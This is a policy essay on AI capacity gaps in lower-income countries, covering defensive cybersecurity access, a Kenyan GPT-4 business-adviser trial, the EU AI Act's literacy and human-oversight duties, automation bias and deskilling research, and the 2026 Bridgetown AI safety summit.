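The weaker networks are already under pressure. *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu, allAfrica, 2026) cites an INTERPOL report with information from 36 African countries. AI was involved in 55% of reported cybercrimes, and reported losses rose from $192 million to $484 million, though better reporting may explain some of the increase. INTERPOL also found scam centres in 72% of the countries surveyed. Scams work by deceiving people, so a tool that finds flaws in code would not have prevented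 all of these losses, but it might have prevented some. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email and made fake phone calls.

Anthropic has since tried to share the model's results without giving users direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a security product can run Mythos in the background and give the user a suggested fix or a warning, with no way for the user to request an attack. This addresses much of the worry about criminals using the model, and it should let Anthropic be less selective about whom it serves. But Anthropic's own scanner requires a person to review and approve every fix, and customers can scan only code that they own. A clinic that runs a vendor's closed software has no code to scan and probably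 has nobody who can judge a fix.

### Pooled defence and open models

Countries that cannot get the strongest models on their own could act together. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, are stronger together. The European Union is a small example. Its cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos in June, and one expert team there can check findings and warn 27 governments, some of which could not afford such a team.

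Pooling would help most with checking reports and deciding which flaws are urgent, where skilled people are scarcest, but someone would still have to install the updates on a rural clinic's computers. Few lower-income countries count as middle powers, so they would also have to be invited to join the alliance, and members with strong security teams might see little benefit in adding countries that mostly need help.

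The United Nations' scientific panel on AI described other ways to build AI capacity in its second thematic brief, published in November just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel said that countries can use existing AI services, adapt open-weight models or build their own, and that the choice should depend on the problem and the resources available. Narrow systems and adapted open models can be enough for many local needs. The panel said that the results of any approach depend on data, computing power, skills and institutions. It considered data the most reusable and most neglected of these investments.

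This argument is convincing for crop advice or translation, where a six-month-old model is still useful, but in security a defender's model has to find what attackers can find. Ordinary criminals do not have Mythos either, so a defender with the best open-weight model may be about level with them, but a government's hackers may have something better. An open model on a country's own computers would have kept working through June, but the country would need people to run it and act on what it found.

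### A GPT-4 adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people simply receive access to a strong model. The experiment took place in Kenya and concerned business advice, not security. It used GPT-4, which was new in 2023 and is now far behind the best models. Otis and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 small-business owners, who ran poultry farms, fast-food shops, internet cafés and other businesses. Half the owners, chosen at random, got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others got a standard business guide, a kind of material that people rarely read. Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners three times beforehand and four times in the two months afterwards, and combined their reported revenues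 and profits into one index of performance.

On average, the adviser made no clear difference. But in a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, businesses that started above the median and those that started below it moved in opposite directions.

| Businesses | Effect of the adviser, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Rough change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
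| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| Above the median at the start | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% higher |
| Below the median at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower |

The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones, because the interval for the benefit includes zero. The difference between the two groups, 0.27 standard deviations, is unlikely to be due to chance. All the results are based on owners' own reports over a short period. The typical participant was 26 and had a college degree, so the experiment provides little evidence about older owners with less schooling.

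In 2024 the researchers thought that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds no such difference in the questions or the advice. The two groups differed in which suggestions they carried out. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers, David Holtz, teaches, weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions such as cutting prices or buying more advertising, which cost them money without solving their problem. Stronger owners tended to choose suggestions that suited their own business.

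The health workers in Kano had the same difficulty telling good advice from bad. The Kenyan result applies only partly to security. A programmer can test a software fix before installing it, while a shopkeeper who cuts prices finds out weeks later whether it was a mistake. Deciding which of several thousand flaws to fix first is more like the shopkeeper's decision, and an office with no security staff would have little basis for choosing.

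A trial in Tanzania, also a lower-middle-income country, should show whether training changes the outcome. Its registration, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, describes four groups of self-employed people, who got training, an AI assistant, both or neither. The assistant answered spoken questions in Kiswahili, and users could make five free calls a month for six months. The trial has the untrained comparison group that the Lahore studies lacked, but its lessons cover credit and using mobile phones in business, not the weaknesses of AI. The assistant was available until July 2026, and Innovations for Poverty Action expects results in 2027, according to *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI*.

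## European law's demand for competent overseers

Nobody checked whether the business owners in the Kenyan experiment could judge GPT-4's advice, and no law required them to be able to. The European Union's AI Act does require some organisations to have competent people oversee their AI systems. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It gives duties to both the developer of a system, which it calls the provider, and the organisation that runs it, which it calls the deployer. People who use AI outside their work have none of these duties.

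### Three duties

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to help their staff develop AI literacy, taking account of what the staff already know and whom the system will affect. It applies to every AI system that an organisation uses, including simple ones such as a chatbot that answers a bakery's email.

The other two duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes on a list that includes education, hiring, credit scoring and public services. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the European market are high-risk. In Europe, software that decides who qualifies for food aid would normally count as high-risk, while a shopkeeper's coding agent would not. A provider can exempt a system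 on the list by documenting its judgment that the system poses no significant risk.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. This list covers most of the abilities an operator needs, but it leaves out a fallback.

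The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Training is therefore not enough if an overseer lacks permission to act. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk. If the system helps make decisions about people, deployers must tell those people that it is in use.

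| Duty | Who owes it | Systems covered | Applies from | Highest fine set by the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | All | February 2025, reworded in July 2026 | None for most organisations |
| Make oversight possible (Article 14) | Providers | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployers | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

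According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000 for assigning an incompetent overseer. Cabral (2025) finds it strange that the Act created a literacy duty without a matching fine, though member states may add their own penalties.

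### What the 2026 amendment changed

The original Article 4, quoted in Whittaker's *AI literacy*, required organisations to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a weaker duty to "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy. Organisations no longer have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. An employer whose staff had finished a course but still could not use the system safely might have breached the original duty, whereas providing a suitable course is probably enough to meet the new one.

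The European Union explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. It also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and requires the Commission and member states to support organisations' efforts, especially those of small firms.

The stricter version was replaced before national authorities began enforcing it. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reports that the duty began in February 2025, but that national enforcement would not start until August 2026. The weaker wording took effect on 27 July, about a week before that. The amendment also allows the Commission's AI Office to fine organisations under its direct supervision for breaking any applicable rule in the Act, apparently including Article 4. Those organisations are mainly companies that build AI systems on their own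 general-purpose models. A large AI company could therefore be fined for neglecting its staff's AI literacy, while most of its customers could be fined only if their own country introduced a penalty.

The amendment delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. For the listed uses, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

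Systems already on the market get more time to comply. Suppose a company first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027. As long as the design does not change significantly, the company can keep selling copies, and an employer that buys one in 2029 apparently has no duty under Article 26 to find a competent overseer for it. Public authorities must comply by August 2030, even for older systems. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. The tuberculosis software in South Africa, for example, kept its name and purpose while its scores shifted.

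Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025) reports the Commission's view that AI literacy matters even more for people who oversee AI than for other staff. But until December 2027, a European employer that uses AI to rank applicants must support its staff's AI literacy but has no duty under the AI Act to give anyone the authority to reject the ranking.

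### Automation bias in a law

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They welcome the attention to psychology but object that the Act gives only the provider an explicit duty concerning the bias. Providers can put warnings on the screen, but research links automation bias to many things they do not control, such as tiredness, workload, and whether overseers have to answer for the outcome.

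They also worry that providers will treat the duty as mere notification and satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual. They read the Act's demand for *effective* oversight as requiring providers to check whether their measures work. They argue that deployers share the duty, because the competence and support required by Article 26 should include whatever helps overseers resist automation bias. This interpretation is plausible, but the Act does not state it explicitly.

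The criticism is stronger for working conditions than for design. Article 14 already requires suitable interface tools, and a regulator could object to a screen that hides the evidence against the system's answer. It is much less clear whether "necessary support" limits the number of cases an overseer has to handle. The Act's criteria for classifying a system as high-risk also leave out its tendency to encourage over-reliance.

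Proving a breach would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval may have nothing to do with automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in records such as the timestamps of an overseer's decisions. If an official approved 200 cases in ten minutes, an average of one every three seconds, it would be hard to argue that the official had considered them.

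Sometimes it is unclear whether the system made an error at all. In one example, a provider says its hiring software should select each group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The software then selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software has missed its target, but the difference is one person. A competent overseer might reasonably see this as unfairness or as chance, and European discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

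There is still a good case for keeping the Act general. A law that fixed the number of cases per hour or the design of a warning would suit some workplaces badly and soon be out of date. Research on what reduces automation bias is also unsettled, which may be why the drafters asked only that overseers be aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards being prepared should refer to the latest research. This seems a sensible way to add detail, because standards are easier to revise than the Act.

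A harder problem is that the Act names automation bias, which is relying too much on a system's output, but not the opposite error of relying on it too little. Measures against automation bias can make people reject too much, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this may harm those affected by the decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. If both rest on the same shadow in the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. A radiologist who trusts the AI too little when it disagrees can therefore still be too reassured when it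 agrees.

The Act deliberately favours caution in one case. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person catches half of the wrong matches and rejects 5% of the right ones. If they judge independently, adding the second person cuts the share of wrong matches that get through from 50% to 25% and raises the share of right matches rejected from 5% to almost 10%. That trade-off is reasonable if a wrong match could lead to an arrest. But two people who trust the same system may make the same mistakes, and national law can waive the rule for police and border control.

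### Teachers and an unfair grade

The Act assumes that a competent person who sees an error will correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, each marked as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct and a fair grade was 8; for the rest, only one was correct and a fair grade was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the grade. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

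A teacher who left the harsh grade unchanged would have ended up three points from the fair one. On average, teachers ended up 1.39 points away when they thought a colleague had given the grade and 1.59 when they thought an AI had. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference is 0.30 points, or 22%. The plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%, so the size of the effect is less certain than the 22% figure suggests. When the grade was too generous, it made no clear difference whether teachers thought a colleague or an AI had given it.

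For the law, the label matters less than how much of the error remained under either one. The remaining gap was 46% of the original error when teachers thought they were checking a colleague, and 53% with the AI label. The teachers had the subject knowledge and the authority to enter any grade, and they could see what was wrong from the marks next to the answers. Some may have thought that the five answers did not deserve equal weight, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

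The teachers distrusted the supposed AI grader, rating it well below the supposed colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, but they still corrected less of its harsh error. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. A school would probably choose someone from these groups to oversee its grading software.

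In the experiment, each teacher graded only one invented exercise, for which the researchers gave 50 cents to charity, and the grade did not affect a real student. Teachers might take more care over a real student's work, or less with a hundred exercises to mark. The researchers did not compare teachers with and without AI training, so the results do not show whether Article 4 would help. The doctors in the Lahore trials had taken AI training, and their scores still dropped when the advice contained errors.

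Competent people can do well with AI in a carefully organised programme. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. But the trial had no AI-only group, so it does not show how many of the system's errors the radiologists corrected.

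A deployer can test its own overseers' competence. It could mix 30 outputs known to be wrong into the normal work, count how many the overseer rejects, and remove them all before they affect anyone. It would also have to check how many correct outputs the overseer rejects, since a person who refused everything would catch all 30. If the overseer caught 15, the true catch rate would probably lie between one third and two thirds. This estimate is rough, but it is better evidence of competence than a certificate of attendance, and the test would give a regulator repeated observations rather than a single bad decision. Articles 14 and 26 do not explicitly require such a test.

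### Whether competence lasts

An overseer who is competent when an AI system is introduced may lose that competence over time. Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they rarely used. The best-known recent evidence is the Polish study mentioned earlier, in which the rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If deskilling caused the whole fall, the doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within three months.

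The study only compared results before and after the change, with no comparison group of centres that went without AI, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients may have been different. Norwegian data in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) help to judge the second possibility. Doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients who came for check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came with symptoms. At similar rates, about 22 of every 100 patients would have to move from the first group to the second to produce a six-point fall. That would be a large shift in three months, though a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

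Pedersen and colleagues also tested deskilling directly. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics carried out 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
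| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed clearly from its starting level, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. This is evidence against the Polish result but does not refute it, because the 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland.

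The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors went back to working entirely without AI, which gave them a chance to recover any lost skill, while the Polish centres had only recently begun using it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors were still learning, and their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first, so ordinary practice could have hidden some deskilling. The Norwegian study also lacked a group that never used AI.

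AI might even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in the examinations they later performed. But the study looked back at only six doctors, and differences in talent between them could easily have affected the results.

A randomised trial by Anthropic researchers in early 2026 points the other way for programmers. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task with an unfamiliar Python library and let half of them use an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill most needed to oversee a coding agent. However, those who asked the assistant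 for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code. The trial measured learning over about an hour, so it does not show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

Together, these studies make deskilling a real possibility but do not prove it. The trial of programmers has the strongest design, and it concerns people who never acquired the skill. Failure to learn may be a larger problem than loss of skill for a law that assumes a steady supply of competent overseers. If junior staff learn less because AI does the work, employers will have fewer people to appoint in ten years.

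Article 26 requires overseers to *have* the necessary competence, which suggests a continuing duty, but it doesn't say when that competence must be checked again. Regular work without AI would maintain the skill and show whether it was fading, but patients examined this way would lose the benefit of the AI. In a trial of 685 people that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. At those rates, doctors who did 100 examinations without AI for practice would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients. Practice on recorded examinations would avoid this, but it cannot train a doctor to move the instrument.

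### One overseer in a firm of twelve

The owner of a 12-person company that uses AI to rank job applicants can overrule the ranking, knows the work, and can go back to reading applications by hand if the system fails. In these respects, a small firm may be better placed to oversee AI than a large one, where the person who notices a problem often has to persuade someone else to act.

The firm cannot easily detect faults that appear only across many cases. Suppose its software selects 40% of men and 30% of women. The firm would need about 350 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that difference from luck. With 20 applicants per vacancy, that means 35 vacancies, which a company of 12 people could take decades to reach. Training the owner would not change this. The provider, or a regulator that combined the results of many customers, could find the same fault in weeks.

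A small employer could also share an overseer with other firms. Article 26 seems to allow this, since it refers to "natural persons" rather than employees and lets deployers organise their own resources. An outside specialist would bring AI literacy and could compare several firms' results, but would know less about each job and need the authority to halt a ranking. A trade association could probably provide a specialist more cheaply than its members could each train one.

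The lower cap on fines protects small firms from ruin, and the weaker Article 4 saves them paperwork. Neither makes these firms' hiring decisions safer for applicants, who face the same software whatever the employer's size. A firm that cannot oversee such a system can choose not to use it, which is often realistic for hiring in a small company.

### Copying the Act without the staff

If a lower-income country copied Article 26 word for word, a clinic with no radiologist could stop using its X-ray software, break the law, or name an overseer who lacks the necessary competence. Stopping may mean that nobody reads the X-rays. Naming an unqualified overseer is the easiest option, but by the oversight formula, that person could add more errors than they remove.

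A country that copied the European law would also need the institutions to apply it. The European Union itself postponed its rules because standards and authorities were not ready. Where health systems import AI tools without testing them locally, requiring each hospital to appoint a competent overseer would not by itself produce people able to evaluate those tools.

Some of the Act's duties require much less expertise. A welfare office can tell people that software helped to decide their case, keep the logs, and give a named official permission to restore a benefit while someone checks. A ministry that buys software for many clinics could make the vendor explain each update and supply a test version before releasing it. These steps would make some faults visible to people who already know enough to recognise them, such as a family that knows it has never owned a car, but they would not show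 a nurse which X-ray the software had misread.

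## Training capacity in lower-income countries

To help a nurse spot a misread X-ray, a country needs teachers, equipment to practise on, and experts the nurse can call. Many countries are short of all three. On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations (UN) held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety to narrow the gap between AI's risks and countries' ability to manage them. Barbados is a high-income country, but it has fewer than 300,000 people, so it too can support only a few specialists in any field.

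Before the Bridgetown AI summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that many countries cannot test models built elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the organisers planned only calls to action and pledges, not a negotiated agreement.

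### What the summit asked for

The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

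António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a common framework for managing AI risks and said the summit could help every country test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. He had also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a fact-check of his closing remarks, confirms the fund's $3 billion target.

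| Proposal | Money | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| More investment in AI capacity | No sum reported | None reported |
| Regional pools of GPUs | No sum reported | None reported |
| Testing in local conditions | No sum reported | None reported |
| Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | $3 billion target | None reported |
| Framework for managing AI risks | No sum reported | One year, requested by Guterres |

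Even the one deadline is not firm. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) quotes Guterres asking countries to develop the framework "within the next year". But in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he describes the call from Bridgetown as a call to "begin discussions", which a government could do without ever finishing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for a result. Gill said countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, but it would not be a treaty or regulation.

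The $3 billion fund, which does not yet exist, would be too small to train everyone who uses AI. Developing countries have more than six billion people, so it would provide less than 50 cents per person. It could still pay for a good deal of specialist work. Divided equally among the roughly 75 low-income and lower-middle-income countries, it would give each about $40 million, enough to keep a 40-person testing office open for 20 years at an assumed cost of $50,000 per employee per year. Computing equipment would take some of that money.

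### Mottley's condition of sale

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the summit. She therefore sees safety and inclusion as inseparable. A government that cannot examine a system has to rely on the seller's claims, and the seller may never have tested it on that country's patients or in its languages.

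When asked, Mottley also agreed that the government of Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said that this "has to be a condition of the sale". When the American government suspended Fable 5 in June, foreign customers lost a model they wanted to keep. Mottley's condition would instead let a country choose to cut off a model, even if the supplier was willing to go on selling it.

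Such a clause is much easier to write into a contract than to use well, because somebody in Barbados would have to notice the fault, judge it serious enough to justify the disruption, and have another way of doing the work. The switch would also be little use against an AI agent that a criminal ran from another country. When asked about an agent hacking a Barbadian bank, Mottley agreed that the laboratory behind the agent should have to pay.

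A large AI company may refuse such terms from a small country because it would lose little by giving up the sale. Several countries asking for the same terms would have more influence. The heads of government of the Caribbean Community, a group of mostly small states, have agreed to set up a commission to advise on AI policy. In a related proposal to the summit, French president Emmanuel Macron said companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles before entering a market.

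### What the skills figures measure

Gill, citing the World Bank's 2026 report on AI and development, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. With 80 to 90 high-income countries and about 25 low-income ones, that averages roughly six teams per rich country and one for every four poor countries. These figures leave out lower-middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the teams may differ greatly in size and skill. But a country with no team probably has nobody whose job is to warn hospitals and banks about a new flaw.

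High scores on basic digital skills do not show that a country's workers can oversee AI. In the standard survey questions of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, people report whether they have recently done tasks such as copying a file or using a formula in a spreadsheet. These answers are not independently tested, and someone who can do all of these tasks may still accept a false diagnosis from a chatbot. Low scores are more informative, since people who cannot open a file will struggle to check a system's log.

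Training also has to account for language, which national skills figures do not capture. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that models still perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. A health worker who learns from an English-language course that a chatbot is usually right may trust its Hausa answers too much. The course would need to include an error rate for Hausa, which someone would first have to measure.

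That measurement takes surprisingly little work. Suppose a ministry expects a chatbot to get about 10% of its answers wrong in Hausa and wants to know the true rate to within three percentage points. The formula that WHO uses for tuberculosis screening gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 385

answers to check. At five minutes each, this takes one person about 32 hours. A country that tested five uses of AI in ten languages, and repeated every test after each of four updates a year, would need 200 tests, or about 6,400 hours. Four full-time employees could do that much work.

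But four people could not do all the work, because every checker must know both the language and the subject. With 50 combinations of use and language, the ministry might need 50 people for about 16 working days a year each. For example, a doctor who speaks Hausa would check the medical answers, and a benefits officer who speaks it would check the answers about welfare. Most of these people already work in hospitals and government offices, and their managers would have to release them. Countries that share a language could divide the work. Medical questions that Tanzania wrote in Kiswahili would also be useful in Kenya, although the correct answers might differ where the two countries' treatment guidelines do.

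Regional pools of GPUs would help with the computing part of this work. A testing office could use them to run open-weight models, compare versions, and keep a tested version available after the developer stops supporting it. To examine a closed model that runs on the vendor's servers, the office would still need the vendor's permission and would usually have to pay for each answer. More GPUs would also not address the shortage of Hausa-speaking doctors.

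### Trainers, and staff who leave

AI literacy and subject expertise put very different demands on a country's teachers. Suppose a health ministry wants to give 10,000 workers a 20-hour course in AI literacy, the same length as the Lahore doctors' course. In classes of 25, this would take 400 classes and 8,000 hours of teaching. If each trainer can teach 500 hours a year, eight trainers could finish in two years. Finding eight good trainers may be difficult, but most countries could manage it.

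Subject expertise takes much longer to acquire, three to four years for the health workers in Kano and Kenya. Their teachers need clinical experience, so colleges that hire them may be taking staff from hospitals and clinics.

Departures make this difference larger. If a country trains *T* people a year and a share *q* of those in the job leave each year, the number in the job eventually settles at

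*N* = *T*/*q*

If the country trains 100 new specialists a year and 10% of its specialists leave each year, it ends up with 1,000. If 20% leave, it ends up with 500. Reducing departures from 20% to 10% would therefore double the number of specialists, as would doubling the size of the medical school.

For the short course, the same rise in departures matters much less. With 10,000 trained workers, replacing 10% a year takes 800 hours of teaching and replacing 20% takes 1,600, so the increase would require about one or two more trainers. A ministry concerned about emigration should therefore worry most about losing its doctors, statisticians and security staff. It can also lose them to employers within the country, as when a statistician leaves the health ministry for a bank in the same city and no longer checks the ministry's software.

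### From enrolment to safer operation

When a government reports that it has trained 10,000 people in AI, that figure is usually the number who enrolled. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 6,000 of them finish the course, 3,000 of those can find mistakes in a practical test, and 1,000 of those work in an office that lets them overrule the system. The course has then produced 1,000 effective overseers. Real programmes involve each of these steps, and can do well at one and badly at the next.

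The Lahore trials tested ability but had no untrained comparison group. The Tondo project's results depend on the software, the threshold and the radiologists as well as the teaching, so they cannot show how much the staff learned.

Penda's coaching in Kenya comes closest to showing that training makes operation safer. Officers left fewer alerts unresolved in their ordinary work, although software fixes may have contributed. But the coaching taught them to respond to one tool, which may not prepare them to judge a different one that is wrong more often.

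A ministry could test whether a course works before paying to train thousands of people. It would give the course to a randomly chosen half of a small group, then ask everyone to review the same AI outputs, some with planted errors. Suppose untrained people catch 40% of the errors and the ministry would consider 55% a worthwhile improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the people in each half must together review about 170 errors, assuming every decision is independent.

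With ten errors per person, that would mean 17 people in each half. Decisions by the same person are not independent, though, because some people are better at the task than others. If this means each decision provides about half as much evidence, the ministry needs 33 or 34 people in each half, or just under 70 altogether. The ministry should also count how many correct outputs each person rejects. Repeating the test six months later would show whether the skill had lasted.

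Such a trial would measure ability but not whether the work became safer. To measure safety, the ministry would have to follow trained and untrained offices and count the errors that reached patients or applicants. That takes longer, and the Penda trial shows that a study must be large when serious harm is rare. The small trial is a reasonable place for most ministries to begin.

### Officials, buyers and judges

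Programmers and the people who oversee a finished system need different training. A welfare official can oversee record-matching software without knowing how to build it, but needs to know that two people with similar names can end up in one profile, how to look up the original vehicle record, and how to restore a ration card while someone checks. Training for these officials should come with permission to act on what they learn.

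The people who buy AI systems may deserve training first, because one contract can affect every office in a country. A trained buyer can negotiate a contract that includes test versions, logs and the kind of off switch that Mottley wants. Officials who join after the contract is signed cannot easily add such terms, because the vendor has little reason to agree.

Regulators and judges handle fewer systems than operators do, but can correct mistakes that operators cannot. A regulator has to know enough to recognise which products it is responsible for, a question that arose in Kenya with AI Consult. A judge who hears a case like Bismillah Bee's should know to ask whose car it is and how the state linked the car to the family, but does not have to understand the software's code. A few days of teaching with past cases could cover a good part of this, and a country has far fewer judges than health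 workers to train.

### What to pay for first

The World Bank argues that developing countries do not need the largest models. Indermit Gill, its chief economist, called AI a lifeline for developing economies and said they can benefit without big data centres, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*. But the Bank's *World Development Report 2026* says that importing AI tools is not enough. It recommends adapting them to local languages, institutions and data, building skills steadily, and ensuring that national systems can work with several providers. Being able to change providers also has a safety benefit, because it gives an operator a fallback when one fails or withdraws.

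Others put more weight on speed. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft has an interest in this because it sells AI, but the argument has some force. People in clinics without a doctor already go without care, and a long wait for perfect oversight would harm them too. However, the weaker businesses in the Kenyan experiment did worse with GPT-4, which is a reason for caution.

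At a United Nations discussion of AI divides, an official from the UN's disaster risk office said that closing them means enabling countries to evaluate and govern AI as well as use it. Frontier access and local evaluation compete for funding only partly, because evaluators need access to the models they test. The strongest models matter most to a national security team that must find flaws before attackers do. A country with no such team would probably gain more from creating one than from a licence for Mythos.

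Simpler systems can reduce the skill that operators need, but a system with a narrow purpose, such as tuberculosis software, is not necessarily simple to run. A better rule is to prefer systems whose output the existing staff can check. For example, a nurse who speaks both languages can check the date in a translated appointment reminder but cannot check a reading of an X-ray, however simple the software looks.

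Some governments may reasonably decide to put schools and electricity first. The World Bank argues in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that the gains from AI depend on closing gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Reliable electricity, better schools and clinical training are valuable even if AI disappoints, and clinical training also helps people catch an AI system's errors. A 20-hour AI course is worth much less if the software it covers is withdrawn.

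AI tools are already in use, and most of the health workers who will use them over the next five years have left school, so waiting for better primary education would not help them. The most useful early spending is probably on a small testing office and on trained buyers, since both need few people and can protect many operators who never take a course. Clinical training should continue at the same time because it takes so long. Mass courses in AI literacy can wait until the results of a 70-person trial are available.
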